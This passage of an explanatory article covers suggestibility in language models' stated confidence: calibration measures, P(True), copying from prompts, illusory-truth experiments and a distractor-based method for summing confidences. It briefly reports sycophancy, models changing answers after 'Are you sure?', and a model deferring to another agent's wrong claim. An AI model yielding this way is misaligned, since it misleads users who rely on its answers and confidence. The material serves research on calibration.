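# Suggestibility to presented claims and overconfidence in language models' stated confidence

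## What does it mean for a model's stated confidence to be suggestible?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently whether or not their answers are right. A simple way to judge how far to trust an answer is to ask the model how confident it is. Suggestibility is a possible flaw in this method. The model may state higher confidence in a claim just because the question mentions it.

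Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, illustrate the problem with the actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model with no knowledge of him may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, if asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, although both can't be true. Their ICLR 2026 slides use 90% for both answers. All these figures are illustrative. Wang and Stengel-Eskin hypothesize that presenting a claim to a model raises the confidence it reports in that claim, most of all where it has little relevant knowledge, and that this effect causes much of language models' overconfidence.

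Suggestibility is a rise in a model's confidence in a claim caused by presenting the claim to it. Psychologists use the same word for the tendency of people, especially young children, to alter their memories to match what others suggest. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also relate it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give way to the user. For example, a bare "Are you sure?", which hints at doubt, often makes a model change its answer. The hypothesis is that even a neutral question about Kang's birth year, which gives no hint either way, raises the model's confidence in the claim it presents.

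The kind of uncertainty that matters here is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to missing knowledge. A model that names Lyon when someone asks for a French city, and Lille the next time, need not be missing anything, since the question has many valid answers. A birth year has one. A model that wavers between 1980 and 1990 lacks a fact. (To say that a model "knows" or "believes" something is shorthand, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out, for its ability to produce the sort of text a person with that knowledge would produce.)

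The two answers about Kang are also incoherent, meaning that they break a rule of probability. The probabilities of incompatible claims can sum to at most 1, but these sum to 1.2. This shows that something is wrong without anyone having to look up the actor's birthday, which is why researchers look for the effect by adding up a model's confidences in incompatible answers. Coherent confidences can still be wrong, though. A model that gave 95% to 1990 and 5% to 1980 would be coherent even if Kang was born in some other year.

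### Two ways of asking

Verbalized confidence is a model's answer to a question about how likely a claim is to be true. The term covers two procedures. In one of them the model writes a number, in reply to a prompt such as this:

> Question: In what year was the actor Kang Ji-hwan born? Candidate answer: 1980. How confident are you in this answer? Reply with a percentage and nothing else.

The other procedure asks for a verdict:

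> Question: In what year was the actor Kang Ji-hwan born? Candidate answer: 1980. Is this answer right? Reply Yes or No.

P(True) measures a model's confidence from the probabilities behind the word it prints. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. P(True) is the probability of "Yes" divided by the summed probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If a model puts 0.54 on "Yes", 0.36 on "No", and the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, P(True) is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Calculating it requires the token probabilities, which companies that sell the use of their models often withhold, whereas a written percentage can be read from the reply.

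Both prompts contain the year 1980 because a question about how likely a claim is has to state the claim. Some prompts instead ask the model for its own answer and a percentage in a single reply, but that answer is already in the text when the model writes the percentage. So if the presence of a claim raises confidence, every confidence score of this kind may be affected, and there is no unaffected score to compare it with.

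### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its claims that are true, so 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. It is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than that share. For example, a model that answers ten questions with 90% confidence each and gets six right is overconfident by 30 points. The three usual measures quantify this error in different ways.

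Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of claims with similar confidence. Researchers usually divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and weight the gap in each interval by the number of claims in it. Here, all ten answers fall into one interval, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and truth, where truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, which gives (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better for both measures. The confident model therefore scores worse than a model that always said 50%, which would have a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions.

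AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that a random true claim gets higher confidence than a random false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Six true claims and four false ones make 24 pairs. If all ten claims get the same confidence, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

Two other ways of scoring the same ten answers show how far the measures can come apart:

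| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1 |

The model in the second row has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The stated confidence of the model in the third row separates all its right answers from its wrong ones, even though its ECE is fairly poor.

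The first two rows are also extreme cases of saturation, the bunching of confidence scores at a few values, usually near the top of the scale. Saturation is harmful in itself, because a user who wants to accept only the safest answers can't set a cutoff that separates them from the rest. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured P(True) for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a thousand trivia questions. In about a third of all pairs of answers, both answers had the same score. Any cutoff that let through an acceptable share of the right answers also let through 24% of the wrong ones.

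### From P(True) to the models of 2026

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions and then judge, in a true-or-false format, whether their own answers were correct. The scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. They became reasonably calibrated with twenty examples, and improved further when the model saw several of its other attempts at the question before judging one.

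The same paper has a measure, P(IK), that needs no candidate answer. IK stands for "I know". Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each question and trained the model to predict how often it would be right. This avoids the problem of the presented claim, but P(IK) only estimates whether the model can answer the question, so it can't be used to judge whether 1980 is a better answer than 1990.

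A year later, written percentages looked like an advance. By then the widely used chatbots had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward replies that people rate highly, and there were signs that this training made the model's internal probabilities less well calibrated. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several ways of getting confidence out of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The models' written percentages were usually better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers, estimated from repeated samples, and often cut the ECE by about half. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, it fell from 0.140 to 0.068. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, it fell only from 0.451 to 0.389, which left the model badly overconfident.

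Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. Average ECE across eight sets of questions ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, so stronger models did better, but GPT-4's average AUC was only 0.627. Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. In one test on school mathematics, GPT-4 gave 100% to every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though its scores gave no information about which answers were wrong.

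Overconfidence now varies from model to model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and compared their Brier scores, partly because ECE changes with the choice of intervals. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and tended to be underconfident. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

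Newer models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, and that almost all its confidence ratings were in the top tenth of the scale. Anthropic's Fable 5 was at worst mildly overconfident in the same tests. Small models' ratings are still the most concentrated near the maximum. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

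### Overconfidence from other causes

These figures show that confidence is too high, but none of them is evidence of suggestibility by itself. Confidence can be too high for reasons unrelated to the claim appearing in the question.

Training is the most familiar influence on a model's stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) finds that instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) worsens calibration, and it collects several explanations from earlier work. The reward models that stand in for human raters during training often give higher scores to confident replies, correct or not. Optimizing for the preferred reply can also concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that may be right. And training teaches models to answer when "I don't know"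 would be more accurate. Prompt wording also affects stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models, finds that cues about attitude inflate the stated numbers without bringing them closer to the model's internal confidence.

Noise alone can have a similar effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years. Their stated confidence was 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of twenty years, when the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions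 and too low on easy ones. Suggestibility could also explain the overconfidence on hard questions, but a bias that only raises confidence would not produce the underconfidence on easy ones.

A model can be very overconfident even when the prompt contains no proposed answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that passed an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). The forecasts were still of some use for ranking the conjectures, with an AUC of 0.714. Part of the overconfidence may come from the selection, since the problems a model rates most promising will tend to include those it has overrated.

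Suggestibility would differ from overconfidence in how a model's confidence changes when the claim changes. A model with a firm false belief about Kang Ji-hwan might give 95% to 1990 and 2% to 1980, which would make it badly overconfident but not suggestible. A suggestible model with no information about him would give a high number to either year when that year appeared in the question.

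## Why would a claim gain credence from appearing in the prompt?

A language model learns by predicting text, and in most text a fact stated once is a good guide to what comes later. An article that gives the actor Kang Ji-hwan's birth year in its first line will usually give the same year further down, so a model with no information about him can predict the later mention fairly well by repeating the first. That habit could be one source of suggestibility. A model may also treat the question as a hint, because people who ask whether someone was born in 1980 often have a reason for naming that year.

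### Copying to fill a gap

The idea that models copy when they lack knowledge is older than the suggestibility hypothesis. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of epistemic uncertainty in a model's next-token probabilities. These probabilities can be spread out because the model lacks a fact, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but they can be equally spread out after "Vänern is" because many continuations would be fine. Ahdritz and colleagues guessed that the model would copy a hint more readily when it lacked a fact.

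Their in-context learning test works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt and note its most probable next tokens. For the lake sentence these might include "Sweden" and "Finland".
2. Choose one candidate and build a longer prompt from two copies of the original. The first copy ends with the candidate, and the second is left open. A document separator, a special token that marks the start of a new text, stands before each copy.
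3. Compute the next-token probabilities again and see whether the model now repeats the candidate.
4. Do the same for the other candidates, and keep the lowest entropy. (Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one token has all of them.)

A low result means that a single hint removed most of the model's uncertainty. In this test, that is a sign of missing knowledge. A false hint, such as "Finland", could produce a low result as easily as a true one, such as "Sweden".

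To find out whether a network can learn to copy selectively, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small language model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions written as strings of zeros and ones. The first digit showed the question's type, the next ones identified the question, and the last was the answer. For one type, they drew the answer at random once and kept it fixed, while for the other they drew a new answer every time the question came up. Some training prompts included an earlier copy of the question with its answer.

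In the examples shown, the trained model at first gave the two possible answers about equal probability. When the prompt contained an answered copy of a question with a fixed answer, the model gave more probability to the supplied answer, whether it was right or wrong. On questions with changing answers, its probabilities didn't change. Training would reward this behavior because an earlier copy of a fixed-answer question always had the right answer attached, so copying it helped whenever the model hadn't memorized the answer. Earlier answers to the other type of question were random and had no bearing on the next one. False hints appeared only in the test, and the model had no way to recognize them.

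Real text has no labels showing where a model lacks knowledge, so the researchers used a larger model to create them for the tests on LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They took new Wikipedia articles and picked out words that a small model was uncertain about. If the larger model was almost sure of the next token, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. If the larger model was about as uncertain, they assumed that the text itself was hard to predict. They left out the cases in between.

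The test's AUC for telling the two kinds of case apart ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across five combinations of model size and uncertainty level. The baseline, the small model's original entropy, scored 0.52 to 0.56. So the difference in copying is real but weak. Simple classifiers trained on the small model's internal activations reached 0.93 or more on the same kind of task, so copying reflects only part of the information those activations contain about gaps in the model's knowledge.

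The test is also fragile. In one comparison, its AUC was 0.68 with the usual separator and 0.56 without it. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that the separator makes the hint look like a second document, and that a fact found in several documents is one the model could have learned with more training. The test failed on Pythia, a family of open research models, where its AUC was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the baseline's.

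All these results concern next-token probabilities in base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and none of them involve stated confidence. Copying makes a model that has seen "1980" more likely to write "1980", but P(True) depends on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and a written percentage depends on the probabilities of numbers. Copying can cause suggestibility only if the advantage that the prompt gives to the claim carries over to the model's verdict on it.

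### Copying of words that carry no information

Some copying from the prompt has little to do with missing facts. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on factual questions preceded by a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes. Each time, the word from the added text became more probable as the next token, typically by a factor of 10 to 100, though from a very low starting point. They call this contextual entrainment. A model that copied only useful hints would have ignored the random word. The size of the effect does depend on meaning, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

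Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences. They studied 26 models from seven families and found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more probable as the reply, even if it is false, such as "Tokyo is part of France." The effect mostly shrinks as models grow, but slowly. On survey questions about values, the average gain in log-probability per token was 3.91 for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.35 for the one with 32 billion. For false factual statements, the gain rose slightly with size.

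Instruction tuning reduces the loss of accuracy caused by a false statement in the prompt, but doesn't eliminate it. Such a statement cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%, and that of the instruction-tuned version from 79.2% to 55.3%. So the kind of model that people ask for confidence ratings still tends to copy claims from the prompt, although Liu and Chu didn't measure such ratings.

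### The question as evidence

A model may have reason to become more confident in a claim after someone asks about it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that the behavior "may not be strictly irrational", because each estimate rests on different information. Each prompt shows that somebody thought the year it mentions, 1980 or 1990, was worth asking about.

A worked example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a model knows only that Kang was born in one of 40 years, all equally likely, so that each has a probability of 2.5%. The questioner names the true year half the time, and otherwise picks one of the 39 wrong years at random. If Kang was born in 1980, the chance of a question about 1980 is 1/2. If he was born in any other year, it is 1/2 × 1/39 = 1/78. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

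P(born in 1980, given a question about 1980) = (1/40 × 1/2) / (1/40 × 1/2 + 39/40 × 1/78) = (1/80) / (1/80 + 1/80) = 1/2

The same calculation works for every other year. A perfect reasoner who received 40 separate prompts, each naming a different year, would answer 50% every time. The 40 probabilities would add up to 20, though each would be correct. The probabilities of incompatible claims have to sum to at most 1 only when they are all based on the same information. The rule still holds within the prompt about 1980, where 1980 gets 50% and the other 39 years share the rest.

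More generally, if there are *n* equally likely years and the questioner names the right one with probability *q*, the right confidence in the named year is *q*. Adding up the confidences from separate prompts, one for each year, gives *n* × *q*, which exceeds 1 whenever the questioner does better than chance. With 40 years, a questioner who is right only 10% of the time would produce a total of 4.

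This reasoning also predicts a larger effect when the model has less information about the answer. Suppose the model starts with 95% on 1990 and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other years. A question from the same person about 1980 should raise the probability of 1980 from 0.13% to 4.8%, and a question about 1990 should raise that year from 95% to 99.9%. The probabilities from the 40 prompts then total about 2.9, compared with 20 for the model with no information about the year. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's finding of higher totals on questions the model gets wrong is therefore equally consistent with sensible inference and mechanical copying.

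The argument fails when the model itself produced the claim. In a typical confidence check, the model writes an answer and a program puts it into a new prompt. The year 1980 is in the prompt only because the model guessed it. No informed person chose it, so the probability should stay at 2.5%. Raising it to 50% would count the model's own guess as independent support for that guess. The same applies to distractors, the alternative claims that a model writes to compete with its main answer. If a program asks about each of the 40 years, only one is correct, and a model that gives 50% each time is overconfident by 47.5 points on average.

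The model may not be able to tell who proposed a candidate answer, though, because a fresh prompt often doesn't say. If it assumes that the candidate came from a fairly well-informed person, it may be right about most prompts and wrong about this one. Its stated confidence is then a reasonable estimate of how likely 1980 is given that somebody suggested it, and the mistake is to read it as the model's confidence before the suggestion.

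Training rewards copying because earlier mentions tend to be informative, so copying and inference are hard to tell apart in ordinary prompts. They can be distinguished when a mention plainly carries no information, for example when the prompt says that a program drew the year at random. A model that reasons about evidence should ignore such a mention, but one that copies by habit would still be affected.

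### Confidence after true, false and irrelevant text

If any extra text made models more confident, there would be nothing special about presenting a claim. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, provide a check on this. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer questions and state their confidence, either with no added text or with a passage in front. The true passages supported the right answer. In the conflicting passages, a contrary sentence replaced every true one. The irrelevant passages belonged to other questions in the same set. The question sets were SciQ (science), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and these were the average confidences:

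| Model and questions | No added text | True | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 92.2% | 79.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 74.0% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 98.6% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 93.3% | 86.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 92.4% | 99.1% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

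Irrelevant text lowered confidence in five of the six rows, by up to 14 points, so lengthening a prompt isn't enough to raise a model's confidence. Kim and colleagues also tried passages from a different field, such as mathematics solutions in front of science questions. Confidence was then closer to its level with no added text, which suggests that the models had been confusing related topics with the one in the question.

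The figures for conflicting text are harder to interpret because the models rated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. In an illustration from the paper, a model reads that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts (the right answer is mitochondria), answers "chloroplasts" and states 80% confidence. If it had previously answered "mitochondria" with 90% confidence, the average would fall, even though the passage had presumably raised its confidence in chloroplasts from near zero to 80%. A lower average in this column is therefore not evidence against suggestibility.

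GPT-3.5's mathematics results come closest to what the hypothesis predicts. The model solved only 7.8% of the problems without added text. Conflicting text reduced its accuracy to 2.3% but raised its confidence from 74.0% to 93.1%. GPT-4o, which solved 24% without added text, became less confident when given conflicting text, so the effect doesn't always occur, even on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

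Another experiment by Kim and colleagues bears on the idea that models treat text as evidence. On the science questions, both models stated higher confidence when the supporting passage cited an authoritative source than when it cited an anonymous post or a private individual. A reasoner should weigh sources this way, but both models were less accurate with the authoritative source.

### Experiments that vary exposure

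A more direct test would show a model the same claim in some prompts and not in others, without arguing for it, and then ask how true the claim is. Psychologists have run such experiments on people since 1977 and call the result the illusory truth effect. People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even if that encounter gave no evidence for it. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. A similar effect in a language model would connect copying to confidence, because the model would also rate a claim as truer when the prompt had made it more predictable.

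In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Participants rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", each for its truth, interest, sentiment or importance. They then rated another 32, half of which they had seen in the first round. GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so its second prompt included the first-round statements and its ratings of them.

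Rating a statement for something other than truth raised GPT-3's later truth rating of it by 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 6, for statements it would otherwise have placed in the middle. For people, the gain was 0.26 points. There was no gain when the first rating was also for truth, perhaps because GPT-3 could then reuse the rating already in its prompt. Earlier exposure had no comparable effect on ratings of interest, sentiment or importance.

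Newer models don't all behave this way. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same statements in a simulated social media feed. The model played a user who scrolled through five pages of four posts each, with one statement repeated on every page. In the same conversation, it then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. On average, Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements 1.01 points higher for truth than new ones, Gemma-3-4B 0.98 points higher and Llama-3.1-8B 0.10 points higher. GPT-5-nano showed no significant difference. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important, by an even larger margin, so familiarity seems to raise its ratings in general.

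This design can't measure the effect of a statement's first appearance, which matters most for confidence scores. A model can't rate a statement without seeing it, so even the "new" statements appeared once, in the rating question. Bouleimen and colleagues in effect compared six appearances with one. The five extra appearances made no difference to GPT-5-nano, but the first could still have had an effect. The model was also invited to comment on or share posts in the feed, and any favorable comment would have remained in the conversation when the ratings began.

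In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) recorded confidence itself, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The model answered 53 factual questions that it couldn't reliably answer from memory. In some trials it could only search the web, and in others it could also open pages and run code. Some prompts included another AI agent's claim about the answer. The wrong claims were near misses, such as the date of a publication instead of the date of the event.

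| Claim in the prompt | Tools | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the wrong claim | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search only | 32.5% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Wrong, shown at the start | Search only | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| Wrong, shown after the model's first answer | Search only | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
| Correct, shown at the start | Search only | 99.5% | n/a | 77.2 |
| None | All | 97.6% | 0% | 91.3 |
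| Wrong, shown at the start | All | 95.3% | 4.2% | 90.9 |

When the model could only search, a wrong claim at the start raised its confidence by almost 24 points and left its accuracy about the same. When it could check properly, the claim had almost no effect on confidence. We would expect this if models rely on the prompt where they lack information.

Confidence may also have risen partly because the model deferred to the other agent, or because its searches turned up pages that seemed to support a wrong claim close to the right answer. The model also gave its confidence in its final answer, which the claim often changed, so the experiment doesn't track confidence in one fixed claim. Liu treats the results as exploratory because the model exceeded its tool-call limit too often to pass a check set before the experiment. Still, with search only, the model was right 99.5% of the time after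 a correct claim and 34.0% of the time after a wrong one, but its mean confidence differed by only 8 points.

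## How is the effect measured?

Researchers can't compare a model's verbalized confidence before and after a claim appears, because any question about the claim has to state it. Instead, they measure total confidence by asking the model about incompatible answers to one question, each in a separate prompt, and adding up the confidences it reports. For the two birth years on Wang and Stengel-Eskin's slides, the total is 1.8.

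### What the total estimates

Wang and Stengel-Eskin treat the bias as a multiplier. Let *s*(*c*) be the confidence a model states in claim *c*, and *u*(*c*) the confidence it would have if the question had no influence. They assume that

*s*(*c*) = *β* × *u*(*c*)

and that *β* is about the same for every answer to one question, because all the answers draw on the same knowledge. If the list of answers is complete and the answers exclude one another, the underlying confidences *u*(*c*) sum to 1, so the stated confidences sum to *β*. The total then estimates how many times too high the model's confidence is. With 40 equally likely birth years, for example, a model that states 50% every time has a total of 20, and each figure is 20 times too high.

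A common multiplier can only be roughly right, since stated confidence can't exceed 100%. With a multiplier of 20, an underlying confidence of 10% would become a stated confidence of 200%. The total also misses part of the bias when the list is incomplete. If researchers ask the model about only ten of the 40 years and its stated confidence is 10% for each, the total is 1, although every figure is four times too high. So a total below 1 doesn't rule out suggestibility. Such a total is also consistent with the rules of probability, because the true answer may be missing from the list.

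Each candidate answer needs its own prompt. If one prompt lists them all, the model can use arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100, even with no information about the subject.

### Finding the competing answers

The best distractors for this purpose would be the answers in which the model has the most confidence, but finding them directly would take a separate confidence question for every possible answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin instead use the answers that the model is most likely to write, reasoning that a model tends to write what it would also find plausible when checking. But among ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to write had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions.

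Sampling answers at random builds the list slowly, because the same few probable answers keep coming up. Beam search avoids the repeats by building several answers in parallel. At each step it extends every partial answer with possible next tokens and keeps only the most probable results. If it keeps ten at each step, it ends with ten different token sequences, the most probable it has found.

Companies that sell access to their models usually don't offer beam search. If they do provide the probabilities of the top few tokens, an approximation is possible:

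1. Have the model write its main answer, and record the most probable alternatives at each token.
2. Cut the answer off at each token and put one of the alternatives there instead. This gives a set of new beginnings.
3. Rank the beginnings by probability.
4. Give the most probable ones back to the model, one at a time, and ask it to complete each into an answer.

When they have no token probabilities, Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask the model to list its ten best guesses with a probability for each. They discard these probabilities and ask about each guess again in a separate prompt.

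Biographies need another method, because a paragraph about a person contains many claims and no single question. A program first splits the paragraph into short claims. The model then receives each claim with an instruction to write a similar statement that is plausible but false. One example in the prompt changes "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" to "Barack Obama was born in Kenya". Beam search on this prompt produces several distractors per claim.

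A model that knows little about a subject may write distractors an expert would reject at once. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that this does no harm, because the distractors only have to be plausible to the model that wrote them. A distractor may even be true, as long as it contradicts the main answer.

### Discounting overlapping answers

Adding up the raw confidences would count some answers twice. "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins" are nearly the same answer, so a model can have high confidence in both without inconsistency. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this with a small natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two statements and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They use these estimates to compute two weights for each distractor *c*.

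The uniqueness weight discounts duplicates:

*w*(unique) = 1 / Σ P(*c′* entails *c*)

The sum runs over all the distractors *c′*, including *c* itself. A distractor that no other distractor entails gets a weight of 1. Two distractors with the same meaning get 1/2 each, so together they count once.

The contradiction weight discounts claims that could be true alongside the main answer *m*:

*w*(contra) = [P(*m* contradicts *c*) + P(*c* contradicts *m*)] / 2

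The total confidence is then the confidence in the main answer plus the weighted confidences in the distractors:

total = *s*(*m*) + Σ *s*(*c*) × *w*(unique) × *w*(contra)

One trivia question is about what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", and beam search generated nine distractors. The confidences are P(True) values.

| Answer | Confidence | *w*(unique) | *w*(contra) | Contribution |
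|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | – | – | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
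| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to 5.92 (the paper's total is 5.91; the difference is due to rounding). Without the weights, the sum would be 7.83. With them, the two jars of pickles together count as about one item, and "A secret weapon" hardly counts, since a gun can be one. The model rejected the binoculars and doubted the honey, but it was certain or nearly certain of a gun, a bomb, drugs and pickles.

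The inference model's verdicts affect the result. A cello case could hold both a gun and a bomb, and the two count as contradictory only because the question seems to have one answer. Other verdicts look like mistakes. In one example for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the question was how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The distractors included "Twenty years" and "22 years", and both got a uniqueness weight of about 1/2, as if they were the same answer. Still, the weights improve calibration overall. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin left them out and divided each confidence by the unweighted total, the ECE roughly doubled, from 0.171 to 0.358.

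The question about the mufti also shows how much a total can depend on the procedure. GPT-4.1's main answer was 17 years, with a P(True) of 0.85. It gave 0.90 to the right answer, three years. The weighted total was 6.19. When the researchers instead asked for a list of guesses and written percentages, the guesses were the whole numbers from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 gave 100% to eight of them and 80% to the other two, and the total was 9.56.

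In one example from the biographies, stray asterisks account for almost all of the excess. Qwen3-8B had written that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. It gave a confidence of 0.07 to the distractor that she played Chandni in that film, but 1.00 to the same sentence with stray asterisks in it. The total was 1.48, and it would have been about 1 without the version with asterisks.

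### Comparing right and wrong answers

High totals show incoherence, which under the hypothesis should be greatest on questions where the model lacks knowledge. To test this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran a preliminary study with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each question, they generated ten claims, measured P(True) for each, and computed the weighted total, which could range from 0 to 10. They then compared the totals for questions the model had answered correctly with those for questions it had answered incorrectly, using correctness as a proxy for knowledge.

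They set out three possible results:

| How the model behaves when it answers wrongly | Predicted totals |
|---|---|
| It is suggestible and accepts many of the claims | Higher for wrong answers than for right ones |
| It recognizes that it doesn't know | About 0 for wrong answers and about 1 for right ones |
| It is confident in a false answer, for example because of a misconception | Similar for both |

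In the second case, the model would assign low confidence to its own wrong answer and to all the distractors. In the third, it would assign most of its confidence to a single answer, whether or not it was true.

The results were mixed, but overall they fit the first prediction. Many wrong answers had totals near 0, which means that the model often gave low confidence to every claim when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency across questions. Other wrong answers had very high totals, and this long tail helped give the wrong answers a higher mean and median than the right ones. The text of the paper doesn't state how large the difference is.

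The same trend appeared in two repeats, each with a main answer and ten distractors, so totals could reach 11. One used claims from generated biographies. The other used GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models. The GPT-4.1 result shows that the pattern isn't limited to small models.

Correctness is a noisy measure of knowledge. A model that has narrowed Kang's birth year down to two candidates will pick the right one about half the time while still being uncertain. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give this as the reason a substantial share of the right answers also had totals above 1. A model with a misconception, by contrast, is wrong without being uncertain.

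Grading adds more noise. A small Llama model graded the trivia answers, and it agreed with one of the paper's authors on 96 of 100 sampled questions. They disagreed on the cello question, where the expected answer was "A machine gun" and it is unclear whether "A gun" is specific enough. Biographies are even harder to grade. In a sample biography that describes Kang as the lead singer of a pop group, born in 2001, the automatic grader marked 13 of 26 claims as correct. It accepted the claim that he "is dedicated" but rejected the claim that he "has natural talent".

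If these errors are random, they hide part of the difference between the two groups. But they may not be random, because questions that a model gets wrong may also tend to be vaguer or have more plausible answers. Either could raise the total without any suggestibility.

### Newer models with the evidence in front of them

Studies from the autumn of 2026 have tested the coherence of newer models, though none was designed to measure suggestibility. The measure closest to total confidence is in *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), which used 160 items with three possible labels each. For 100 items, models judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, they judged whether the text of a biomedical study supports a yes answer, a no answer or neither. The prompts explained that exactly one label applies, so the three confidences should sum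 to exactly 1 and no weights are needed.
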